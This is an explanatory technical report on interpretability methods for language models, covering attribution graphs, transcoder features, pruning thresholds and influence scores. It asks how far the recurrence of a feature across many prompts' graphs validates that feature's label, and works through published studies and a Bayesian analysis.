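# Recurring features across many attribution graphs as validation of feature interpretations

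## What a feature label claims and what an attribution graph shows

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, learned units that are each active on a small share of inputs, and its edges show how much one node raised or lowered another's value. Researchers give the features short, plain labels, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and use them to read the graph as a series of steps. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

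Feature labels are informed guesses, and researchers look for ways to check them. One possible check is recurrence, where the same feature appears in the same role in the graphs of different prompts. If a feature labeled "Texas" appears in forty graphs, the label may or may not be better supported than it was after one. That depends on what the label claims and how much of that claim a graph can provide evidence about.

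### Replacing the MLP with features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the next token. At each token position it carries a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information between positions, or an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes the information at each position with a large bank of neurons.

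The neurons would be the obvious things to label, but most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, put this down to pressure on the model to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a vector h from the model and computes

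z = f(Eh + b), then h′ = Dz + c

where E, D, b and c are learned and f never gives a negative value. Each entry of z is one feature. Training rewards an accurate h′ and keeps most entries of z at zero. Because z is much longer than h, often 32 times longer or more, there is room for a feature to specialise in one concept.

The type of dictionary depends on what h′ has to match. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its own input activations. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to produce that layer's output, so it approximates the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) prefers transcoders for tracing steps through a model because an SAE does not capture an MLP's general input-output behavior. These dictionaries are large; the per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

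Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT therefore reconstructs each layer's MLP output by summing the contributions of features at that layer and all earlier ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the current form of attribution graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. About 235 of those features are active on an average token.

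Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make attribution graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the information over several layers, the CLT graph does not show this.

### Building the graph for one prompt

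*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard worked example, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The question is whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

The first step is to replace every MLP layer with its transcoder reconstruction. On its own, the result is a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer research model, the copy with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

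So the researchers add an error term at every position and layer, equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. The copy, which they call the local replacement model, now matches the original exactly on this prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

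Next they freeze the attention patterns (the numbers that set how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold. The input to any feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which makes exact edges possible.

Because attention is frozen, the graph records what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends on "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier token "Sally". It omits that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover attention patterns.

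The nodes of the finished graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

edge(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

Part of that weight is a virtual weight, a direct connection through the residual stream that is the same on every prompt. The rest comes from paths through the frozen attention layers and changes with the prompt. A "Texas" feature can therefore be equally active in two graphs and still affect the same later feature by different amounts.

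In a toy graph with three nodes, a "Dallas" feature has activation 2 and feeds both a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin".

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Dallas → Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Texas → Austin | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |

The input to "Texas" is 4. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 4. The input to "Austin" is 1 + 3 = 4.

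Real graphs have far too many nodes to read, so researchers rank them by node influence, a score for how much a node affects the output through all paths. To compute it, they drop the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total input to its target, which gives the shares in the last column. These shares form a matrix A. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path, so A holds all paths of one step, A² all paths of two steps, and so on. The sum over all of them is

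B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the toy graph, the influence of "Texas" on "Austin" is 0.75. "Dallas" has 0.25 by the direct edge and 1.00 × 0.75 by way of "Texas", which makes 1.00 in total. That is as it should be, since everything in this graph starts from "Dallas". When a graph has several candidate outputs, each node's score is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

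Influence is calculated without the signs of the weights, so a feature that scores highly in forty graphs could be pushing the answer up in some of them and down in others. For example, if the weight from "Texas" to "Austin" were −0.75, the "Texas" feature would push the answer down, but its influence would still be 0.75.

Pruning then keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and it determines which features appear in the graph, so a feature can be active on a prompt and still be missing from its graph. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at 0.8 and 27 at 0.7.

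Even a pruned graph usually has many nodes that seem to play the same role, and researchers group these into supernodes. In one acronym prompt, three features each responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. In the grouped graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut to the answer that skips Texas, so the two-step route operates alongside something like memorisation.

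The number of features in a supernode labeled "Texas" depends heavily on who draws it. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had 1,182 features left at their threshold. Their automatic method put 458 of these into eight supernodes, while the human-made version of the same graph has 21 features in five. Two graphs can each contain a "Texas" supernode without sharing a single feature. A recurring supernode name is therefore weaker evidence than a recurring dictionary feature, and this report is concerned with recurring dictionary features.

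### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers usually start by running the model over a large body of text, recording the feature's activation at every token, and reading samples from the top of the range (often from lower down too). If the top samples all mention Texas, the label is fairly obvious. This method works best for features in early layers, many of which respond to particular words.

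Features in late layers are often easier to describe by the output tokens they promote, and these features get labels of the form "say X". Different evidence can produce a very different label. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that a language model labelled "citation numbers" from its top-activating texts. A newer method also listed the token right after each activation peak, which was always "8", and the label became "say 8". The list of promoted tokens didn't help here because those tokens were unrelated to the number 8.

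Features in the middle layers are harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues describe them as more abstract, and also look at the nodes that feed each feature and the nodes it feeds. They generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but human labelling is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites one to two hours of a researcher's time for a fully annotated graph. Its pipeline gives a language model five top-activating texts for each feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. The model describes each feature, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs between about five and sixty cents a graph. The paper lists as a limitation that the pipeline ignores each feature's layer, position and connections to other features.

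A more basic worry is that texts and promoted tokens both describe a feature at the token where it is active, while what drives the feature may lie much earlier in the text. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "locality bias". The paper samples 128 MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measures how much of each neuron's activation comes from nearby text. The preceding eight tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers. Because these measurements are on neurons, they carry over to transcoder features only by analogy. To address the bias, *ADAG* describes a unit by the input tokens that drove it and the outputs it raised or lowered across a set of prompts.

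### Three claims in one label

Labeling a feature "Texas" implies at least three claims. The activation claim is that the feature is active when the text concerns Texas and inactive otherwise. The effect claim is that the feature, when active, raises later features and outputs related to Texas. The generality claim is that both of these hold on prompts nobody has examined.

The activation claim can hold while the effect claim fails. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which predates attribution graphs, tests the two claims separately. The first test checks whether a neuron is active on the texts its description picks out. The second changes the neuron's activation to check whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model processes the concept. The paper applies both tests to the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written and scored highest.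 As predictions of activity, these descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations did not happen and half of the real ones went unpredicted. The second test found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied.

Transcoder features can also fit the same label but have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Their top-activating texts look alike, and both mostly promote tokens for "green", so anyone labeling them from that evidence would give them the same label. Yet suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

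The two features differed in which later features they fed. The one that mattered fed various features about naming colours, including a "say green" feature. The other fed features that generate hex codes, the numbers that stand for colours in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the hex value of green. So the label "green" roughly described when both features are active, but it was much too coarse to describe what each one does.

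Anthropic then tried this on ten groups of similar-looking features, asking the language model Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each group would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 from top-activating texts alone and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream neighbours. Ten groups is a small sample and 0.381 is a poor score, but the result suggests that top-activating texts, the evidence behind most labels, are little help in predicting a feature's effects.

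A feature's outgoing edges in an attribution graph give information about its effects, but only for a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from several laboratories, calls such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Even for that one prompt, the graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original.

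Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a source of hypotheses about the real model. They settle the labels and supernodes first, then test the hypotheses by changing feature activations in that model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes. Any count of how often a feature recurs across published graphs therefore comes from a selected sample.

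Recurrence across graphs serves as evidence that a feature's label holds generally, a claim no single graph can support. Other prompts can also show that a label is wrong. In Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on the word "is", and from that prompt alone it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. They ran the feature on five more prompts they had built around the same concepts. It peaked on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital", and they relabelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

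If a feature keeps its role across forty prompts, how much that supports its label depends on how easily those prompts could have shown the label to be wrong. If all forty ask for the capital of the state that contains some city in Texas, the label "Texas" and the rival label "a US state in a question about capitals" both predict that the feature will appear in every graph, so its recurrence doesn't favor either label.

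## Measuring whether a feature recurs in the same role

Researchers must decide what counts as an appearance before they can count how often a feature recurs. The loosest standard is that the feature is active somewhere on the prompt. A stricter one is that it also survives pruning and appears in the graph that researchers read. The strictest is that it has the same role in that graph: similar inputs activate it, and it raises or lowers the same later features and outputs.

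These standards can give very different counts. Suppose a "Texas" feature is active on 36 of 40 prompts, survives pruning in 22 graphs and has the expected role in 15 of those graphs. It then has that role in 38% of the prompts, or in 68% of the graphs that contain it. The higher figure leaves out every prompt where the feature was missing from the graph, and the label may well have failed on some of those.

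Activity is the easiest to check, since it requires no graph, but even a simple label can fail this test. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts.

### How pruning changes the count

Lowering the pruning threshold can remove a feature from a graph even when the model hasn't changed. The node counts below come from the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at several thresholds, but the ranks are invented. Suppose three graphs all shrink as that prompt's graph did, and one feature ranks 20th by influence in graph A, 40th in graph B and 100th in graph C.

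| Threshold | Nodes left | Graph A (rank 20) | Graph B (rank 40) | Graph C (rank 100) | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | present | missing | missing | 1 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 55 | present | present | missing | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 137 | present | present | present | 3 of 3 |

Whether a feature remains after pruning also depends on the other nodes in the graph. If a few nodes hold most of the influence, they quickly reach the default 80% threshold, and pruning removes the rest. A feature with the same score could remain in a graph where influence is spread across more nodes.

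Published work uses a wide range of cut-offs. Patel and colleagues keep about 585 features per graph at a threshold of 0.7 and 40 to 80 at 0.4, including 42 for the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo generate each graph with a threshold of 0.8, then prune again to keep the features that hold 95% of the cumulative influence, which leaves 1,182 in their Dallas graph. Both papers study Gemma-2-2B but use different dictionaries, so the threshold only partly explains the difference. Recurrence counts from the two papers wouldn't be comparable.

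It would help to give the count at several thresholds and to note whether each missing feature was inactive or pruned. A "Texas" feature's inactivity on a prompt about Texas counts against the label, but if the feature was active and then pruned, its absence from the graph may only reflect the threshold.

### Features that change sign

Node influence is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a feature promotes an answer or suppresses it, and the same feature can do both for different answers. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The basketball features in that graph have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

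Suppose one of these features has activation 3, with a weight of +1 to "basketball" and −1 to "football". On the Jordan prompt, its edge to the answer is +3. On a prompt about an athlete who played both sports, where the answer is "football", the same activation gives an edge of −3. If the absolute values of the other inputs to the answer sum to 9 on both prompts, the feature's share is 3/12 = 0.25 each time. A count based on influence would record two appearances with equal scores, although the feature supported the answer on one prompt and opposed it on the other.

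Here the sign changes because the answer changes. It can also change when attention carries the feature's output to other positions, or when different later features are active in between.

Ameisen and colleagues checked influence against the real model by switching off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is good support for influence as a measure of how much one feature matters to another. But because influence has no sign, they compared it with the absolute size of each change, so the test doesn't cover direction. Birardi and Paulo define influence as signed in their glossary, but they also rank features by its absolute value.

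To keep the signs, one can multiply the signed weights along each path from the feature to the output, add up the products, and multiply the sum by the feature's activation. Strong positive and negative paths can cancel out in the sum, so it makes sense to record the unsigned score as well.

### Effects that recur by construction

Virtual weights are the same on every prompt, so some of a feature's apparent consistency of role is guaranteed. If a "Texas" feature directly raises a "say Austin" feature in one graph, it will do so in every graph where both are active and the positions line up. Finding that direct edge in forty graphs therefore shows only that the two features were active together forty times. The graphs are informative about which features are active together, what attention moves between positions, and what happens to the final output.

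Ameisen and colleagues use this split to summarise a connection over many prompts. For a source feature s and a target feature t, with activations a(s) and a(t) and virtual weight V, they compute

average effect of s on t = V × E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's typical activation when the target is active. If it is 4 and the virtual weight is 0.5, the average effect is 2.

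The correction is needed because virtual weights alone are misleading. With millions of features writing to the same residual stream, two features can have a large virtual weight between them but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect. For a "say a game name" feature, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. Many more of the connections made sense when they were ranked by average effect.

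The average can mislead too, since some connections with tiny virtual weights score highly just because the two features are often active together. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the average effect is zero, however important the connection is. Ordinary attribution graphs miss inhibition for the same reason, since they show only active features.

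### Comparing activity across probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo sort features into roles by running them on probe prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes around them, keeping the sentence structure similar. Their program then runs each feature on every probe and records where it is most active. They call the resulting summary a cross-prompt activation signature.

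The signature depends on a split between functional words, a fixed list of 87 that includes "is", "the" and "of", and semantic words, which carry content. For each feature it records

- the share of probes in which the feature peaks on its most common peak token, and how many different peak tokens it has
- the share of its peaks that fall on functional words, and the program's confidence in that share
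- the gap between its strongest activation on a functional word and its strongest on a semantic word, as a percentage of its overall maximum
- its sparsity, which is (peak − mean) / peak, taken as a median over the probes where it is active

A feature with a peak of 40 and a mean of 4 has a sparsity of 0.9, so its activity is concentrated in a few places. If the mean were 30, the sparsity would be 0.25 and the feature would be active almost everywhere.

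The program then goes through a list of rules and assigns the first role that fits.

| Order | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary (detects one token) | Same peak token in at least 80% of probes, and no other peak token |
| 2 | Say X (promotes an upcoming word) | Functional peak exceeds semantic peak by at least 50% of the maximum, with confidence of at least 0.90, in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship (active throughout) | Sparsity below 0.45 |
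| 4 | Concept (detects related tokens) | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of peaks on semantic words, or a gap below 50% |
| 5 | Review | Everything else, which the analysis leaves out |

For a "say X" feature, the program fills in X by looking for a semantic word within seven tokens of the peak. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The layer-20 feature that looked like a detector of "is" on the Dallas prompt, where it has a weak peak of 3.6 on that word, illustrates the rules. All five probes contain "is", but the feature shows no activity in three of them, which is strong evidence against the "is" label. On "The capital city of Texas is Austin" it reaches 26.3 at "is". On a longer probe that defines a capital, it is active on "as", "the" and "is", and reaches about 63 on the "the" just before "capital". It has more than one peak token, so it fails the dictionary rule.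 All its visible activity is on functional words and it is in a late layer, so its label becomes "Say (capital)".

The probes rule out the original label, but they leave the new one less certain than Birardi and Paulo suggest. They write that the only consistent property of the feature's peaks is that they come immediately before "capital". That is true of the largest value, but the 26.3 comes before "Austin", and the activity on "as the" comes before "seat of government". A rival label such as "about to name or describe a capital city" fits all of these. The difference matters because a feature that promotes the word "capital" would have a different role from one that promotes the names of capitals.

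The order of the rules can also misclassify features. A feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would count as a dictionary feature for "is", even if it promoted the next word. Birardi and Paulo describe "say X" features as belonging to the later half of the network, but their rule allows that label from layer 7 of 26 onward.

The exact cut-offs matter less, since at most 1.5% of features changed role when Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main ones by 10%. The choice of four roles is harder to defend. When they clustered about 8,000 features on the same measurements, the best number of groups was between 8 and 13, depending on the method. When they forced the clustering to produce four groups, these matched the roles assigned by the rules only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Two features with the same assigned role can therefore behave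 quite differently.

The larger limitation is that the signature doesn't record a feature's effects. It records where the feature is active and which layer it is in, and the program uses nearby words to infer what a "say X" feature promotes. A matching signature on forty prompts would therefore support a claim only about when the feature is active. Birardi and Paulo test effects separately by swapping the features of one entity for those of another and checking whether the answer changes.

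### Comparing inputs and outputs

The attribution profiles of Arora and colleagues are closer to a full description of a role, because they cover effects as well as inputs. The experiments use neurons, but the method works with any units. For a neuron with activation m on a given prompt, the profile has two parts:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to candidate j = m · ∂logit(j)/∂m

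Here x(i) is the vector for token i, and logit(j) is the model's score for candidate output j. Input attribution measures how much of the neuron's activation comes from each earlier token. Output contribution measures how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from each candidate's score. Both are signed, so a neuron that raises the score for "Austin" has a different profile from one that lowers it.

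Arora and colleagues group neurons into supernodes by comparing every pair of neurons on each prompt. They compute the cosine similarity of the pair's input profiles and that of their output profiles, and replace negative values with zero. They then take the harmonic mean of the two similarities, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only when both are high.

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean after removing negatives |
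|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row could describe two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", one of which makes "Austin" more likely and the other less likely. An ordinary mean would give them a moderate similarity score, whereas the harmonic mean gives them a low one. The scores are then averaged over prompts and passed to a clustering algorithm.

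On a set of questions about capitals, this put almost no opposites in the same cluster. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs inside a cluster had opposite effects on every output, and with 64 clusters the figure rounded to zero. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, gave 14.4% and 10.3% when applied to the joined profiles. However, the clusters are not very distinct, scoring 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand.

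One cluster in the Dallas graph worked against the answer, "Austin". Its automatic description was roughly "not southern capitals". Setting its neurons to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, a small change in the direction the profile predicts. Unsigned influence could not have distinguished this cluster from the ones that support "Austin".

Attribution profiles would need changes before they could measure recurrence. Arora and colleagues compare two neurons on the same prompt, but measuring recurrence requires comparing one feature with itself on different prompts. The entries of a profile belong to particular tokens and outputs, so someone has to decide that "Dallas" in one prompt corresponds to "Oakland" in another, and "Austin" to "Sacramento". Matching entries is easy for prompts built from the same template, but there may be no sensible way to do it for two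 unrelated texts.

The averaging step also discards the number of prompts where both neurons survive pruning. It averages over only those prompts, so a pair that scores 0.9 on a single prompt gets the same result as a pair that averages 0.9 over fifty. A measure of recurrence would have to report the number of prompts alongside the average.

Arora and colleagues also followed clusters across more than 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They correlated each cluster's attribution with how often a variant produced such advice. They then set the cluster to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, which produced harmful advice 28% of the time without intervention.

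| Cluster label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful advice with cluster at zero | Harmful advice with cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

The first two clusters behaved as their correlations predict, but the other two did the opposite. Variants with more of the "medication safety deflection" cluster produced less harmful advice, which fits its label, but removing the cluster cut harmful advice from 28% to zero. The rise to 38% when the cluster was doubled could be noise, since the margins of error overlap, but the fall to zero is much harder to explain that way. A correlation across 150 prompts can therefore have the opposite sign from a cluster's effect, perhaps because the variants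 differ in many ways at once and something else that varies with the cluster produces the correlation.

Language models can also annotate whole graphs, as in the pipeline of Patel and colleagues. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" for the Dallas prompt, for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. It missed a feature for that step in two of the remaining graphs, and the third contained no such feature.

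That high rate shows that a stage of the reasoning recurs, not that a feature does. The 100 questions have different states and countries as their intermediate step, so different features carry out that stage each time. How finely the pipeline groups features also depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, Texas might get its own group while other southern states share one. The same feature can therefore get different names in two graphs even if it behaves identically in both.

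### How much the graphs of two entities share

Birardi and Paulo measured recurrence in Gemma-2-2B for four kinds of question: the capital of the state that contains a given city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company that makes a given product, and the first name of the painter of a given picture. They compared pairs of graphs by Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. For each shared feature, they also checked whether its supernode stayed the same, changed in a way that fits the new entity ("regrouped"), or changed to something unrelated ("inconsistent").

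| Domain | Pairs | Overlap | Overlap, early layers | Overlap, late layers | Same supernode | Regrouped | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

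The overlap figures appear to compare different entities, such as two states, rather than different phrasings of the same question. Fifty states form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, exactly the number in the table, and the other counts match all the pairs of 21 books, 14 products and 12 paintings. Birardi and Paulo wrote five differently worded prompts for each entity, and their caption describes overlap between feature sets from different phrasings. But comparing the five phrasings of each question would have given ten pairs per entity, or 500 for the states.

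So the table almost certainly compares graphs for different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. The paper also refers to 1,592 "entity pairs", which is the column's total. The figures therefore don't show how many features survive a rewording of the Dallas question, although the caption might suggest that they do.

In the same analysis, features peaked on the same token across reworded prompts 85 to 98% of the time, and on the same type of word (functional or semantic) 93 to 99% of the time. These high rates measure only where a feature is active, not whether it survives pruning or what effect it has.

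For two graphs of equal size, an overlap of 0.465 means that each shares about 63% of its features with the other, and an overlap of 0.286 means about 44%. Birardi and Paulo report that all four domains are well above chance, but two random sets of 200 features from their dictionary of about 2.5 million would share only 0.016 features on average, so even one shared feature would exceed that average. The 1,225 pairs also aren't independent, since each state appears in 49 of them, so they contain much less information than 1,225 independent pairs would.

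Overlap is higher in early layers than in late ones, by a factor of 1.4 for paintings and 3.0 for products. This makes sense for prompts built from a template, because early features respond to words such as "capital" and "state", which appear in every prompt, while late features have more to do with the answer. Paintings are a partial exception, with slightly more overlap in the middle layers (0.311) than in the early ones. Birardi and Paulo are unsure why, but point to the small sample and the high share of error nodes in those graphs.

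Low overlap doesn't necessarily count against the labels. A feature that represents Texas should appear in a graph about Texas but not in one about Oakland, so its absence from the Oakland graph supports the label. A feature for "capital" should appear in both. An average over all features mixes these cases, so it can't show whether the evidence supports any particular label. Testing that requires predicting, for each feature, where it should and shouldn't appear.

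The role columns cover only features that appear in both graphs. Multiplying them by the overlap gives a rough figure for all the features in either graph. For US states, about 36% of the features (0.465 × 0.766) are in both graphs under the same supernode. For books, about 15% are.

Birardi and Paulo think the high rate of inconsistent features for books is probably due to their keyword matching, which handles literary names such as "Anna Karenina" poorly. This is plausible, since the program matches words to decide whether two supernode names are related. If so, the 39.7% includes matching errors as well as real changes of role, and they give no corrected figure. It is also unclear how much the same problem affects products and paintings, where nearly a fifth of shared features are inconsistent.

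### Dallas and Oakland

Birardi and Paulo work through one pair of questions in detail. The answer to the question about Dallas is Austin, and the answer to the one about Oakland is Sacramento.

| Features | Number | Share of influence, Dallas graph | Share of influence, Oakland graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both graphs, same supernode | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, different supernode | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
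| In one graph only | 55 (Dallas), 62 (Oakland) | 21.7% | 19.5% |

The two graphs share 148 of 265 features, an overlap of 0.56. The average for US states is 0.465, and Birardi and Paulo note that this pair is at about the 93rd percentile. The pair is a useful example of how roles change, but it makes recurrence look more common than it is.

Of the 29 features that change supernode, they describe 27 as appropriate to the new entity. The cases they list add up to 25:

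- 15 go from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)"
- 4 go from "Texas" to "California"
- 3 go from "Dallas" to "Oakland"
- 2 go from "Say (Texas)" to "Say (California)"
- 1 goes from "Austin" to "Sacramento"

They count the remaining 4 as inconsistent. Since 25 and 4 make 29, the stated 27 looks like a slip.

Birardi and Paulo treat the new name as correct for the 15 "Say (Austin)" features, because the features now point at the new answer. But both names may be too narrow, and these may be features for saying a state capital, or perhaps any city.

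The naming method makes this likely. The program names a "say X" feature after a semantic word near its peak, which is often "Austin" in the probes for Dallas and "Sacramento" in the probes for Oakland. The program could therefore rename any feature that is active just before a capital's name in this way, whether or not the feature relates to Austin in particular.

Each feature writes fixed vectors to the residual stream, and the prompt changes only their size. If one of the 15 features directly pushes "Austin" twice as hard as "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, it therefore does the same on the Oakland prompt. The model's choice of Sacramento must come from something other than this direct effect, such as the 62 features that appear only in the Oakland graph, or the way later layers combine the feature's output with the rest of the context.

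This last possibility is the best defence of the original names. A feature could contribute to "Austin" when Texas features are active and to "Sacramento" when California features are. Birardi and Paulo say their method gives each feature a role within a family of prompts, and that the feature may have other meanings elsewhere. On this view, "Say (Austin)" fairly describes what the feature helps to do in the Dallas graph.

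A name that changes with every prompt describes the graph more than the feature, and recurrence can't support it. The label "Say (Austin)" implies that the feature is active when, and only when, the model is about to say Austin. Its appearance in the Oakland graph is evidence against that label and supports the broader one "say a state capital". The four features labeled "Texas" in one graph and "California" in another raise the same problem, and "a US state" may be a better label for them.

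Counting regrouped features as having kept their role under a broader label raises the rate of consistent roles from 76.6% to 92.8% for US states and from 65.2% to 81.7% for products. Neither way of counting is right for every feature, because some regrouped features may have a broader meaning while others may be active in both graphs for unrelated reasons.

The graphs for all fifty states could largely settle whether a feature represents "say Austin" or "say a state capital". A "say Austin" feature should appear only in the Texas graph, while a "say a state capital" feature should appear in nearly all of them. To distinguish "say a state capital" from "say a city", researchers would also need prompts where the answer is a city but not a capital, such as a question about the largest city in California.

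## How much recurrence should raise confidence in a label

A feature's recurrence supports a label to the extent that the same recurrence would be less likely if a rival label were true. Four appearances can nearly decide between two labels if they would be very unlikely under one of them, while forty don't help if they are equally likely under both.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the size of the change. For a label L, a rival label R and evidence E, its odds form is

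P(L | E) / P(R | E) = P(L) / P(R) × P(E | L) / P(E | R)

The left side is the odds of the label against its rival after seeing the evidence, and P(L) / P(R) is the odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each label. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favor of the label by ten.

### Twenty similar prompts and five varied ones

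Suppose a researcher builds twenty graphs from the template "The capital of the state containing [city] is", using only cities in Texas. The label is "Texas" and the rival label is "a US state in a question about capitals". Both predict that the feature will appear in 90% of the graphs. Each appearance multiplies the odds between the two labels by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and each absence by 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the feature were missing from most of the graphs, that would count against both labels without favoring either.

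Now suppose the researcher writes five prompts that involve Texas in different ways and never ask about a capital, such as "The Alamo is in the state of". The label predicts the feature in 80% of these, and the rival in 10%. Each appearance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each absence by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Four appearances and one absence multiply them by

8⁴ × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 910

Even if the researcher had started out thinking the rival ten times more likely, the odds would now be 91 to 1 in favor of "Texas".

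| Appearances in five prompts | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 910 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.02 |

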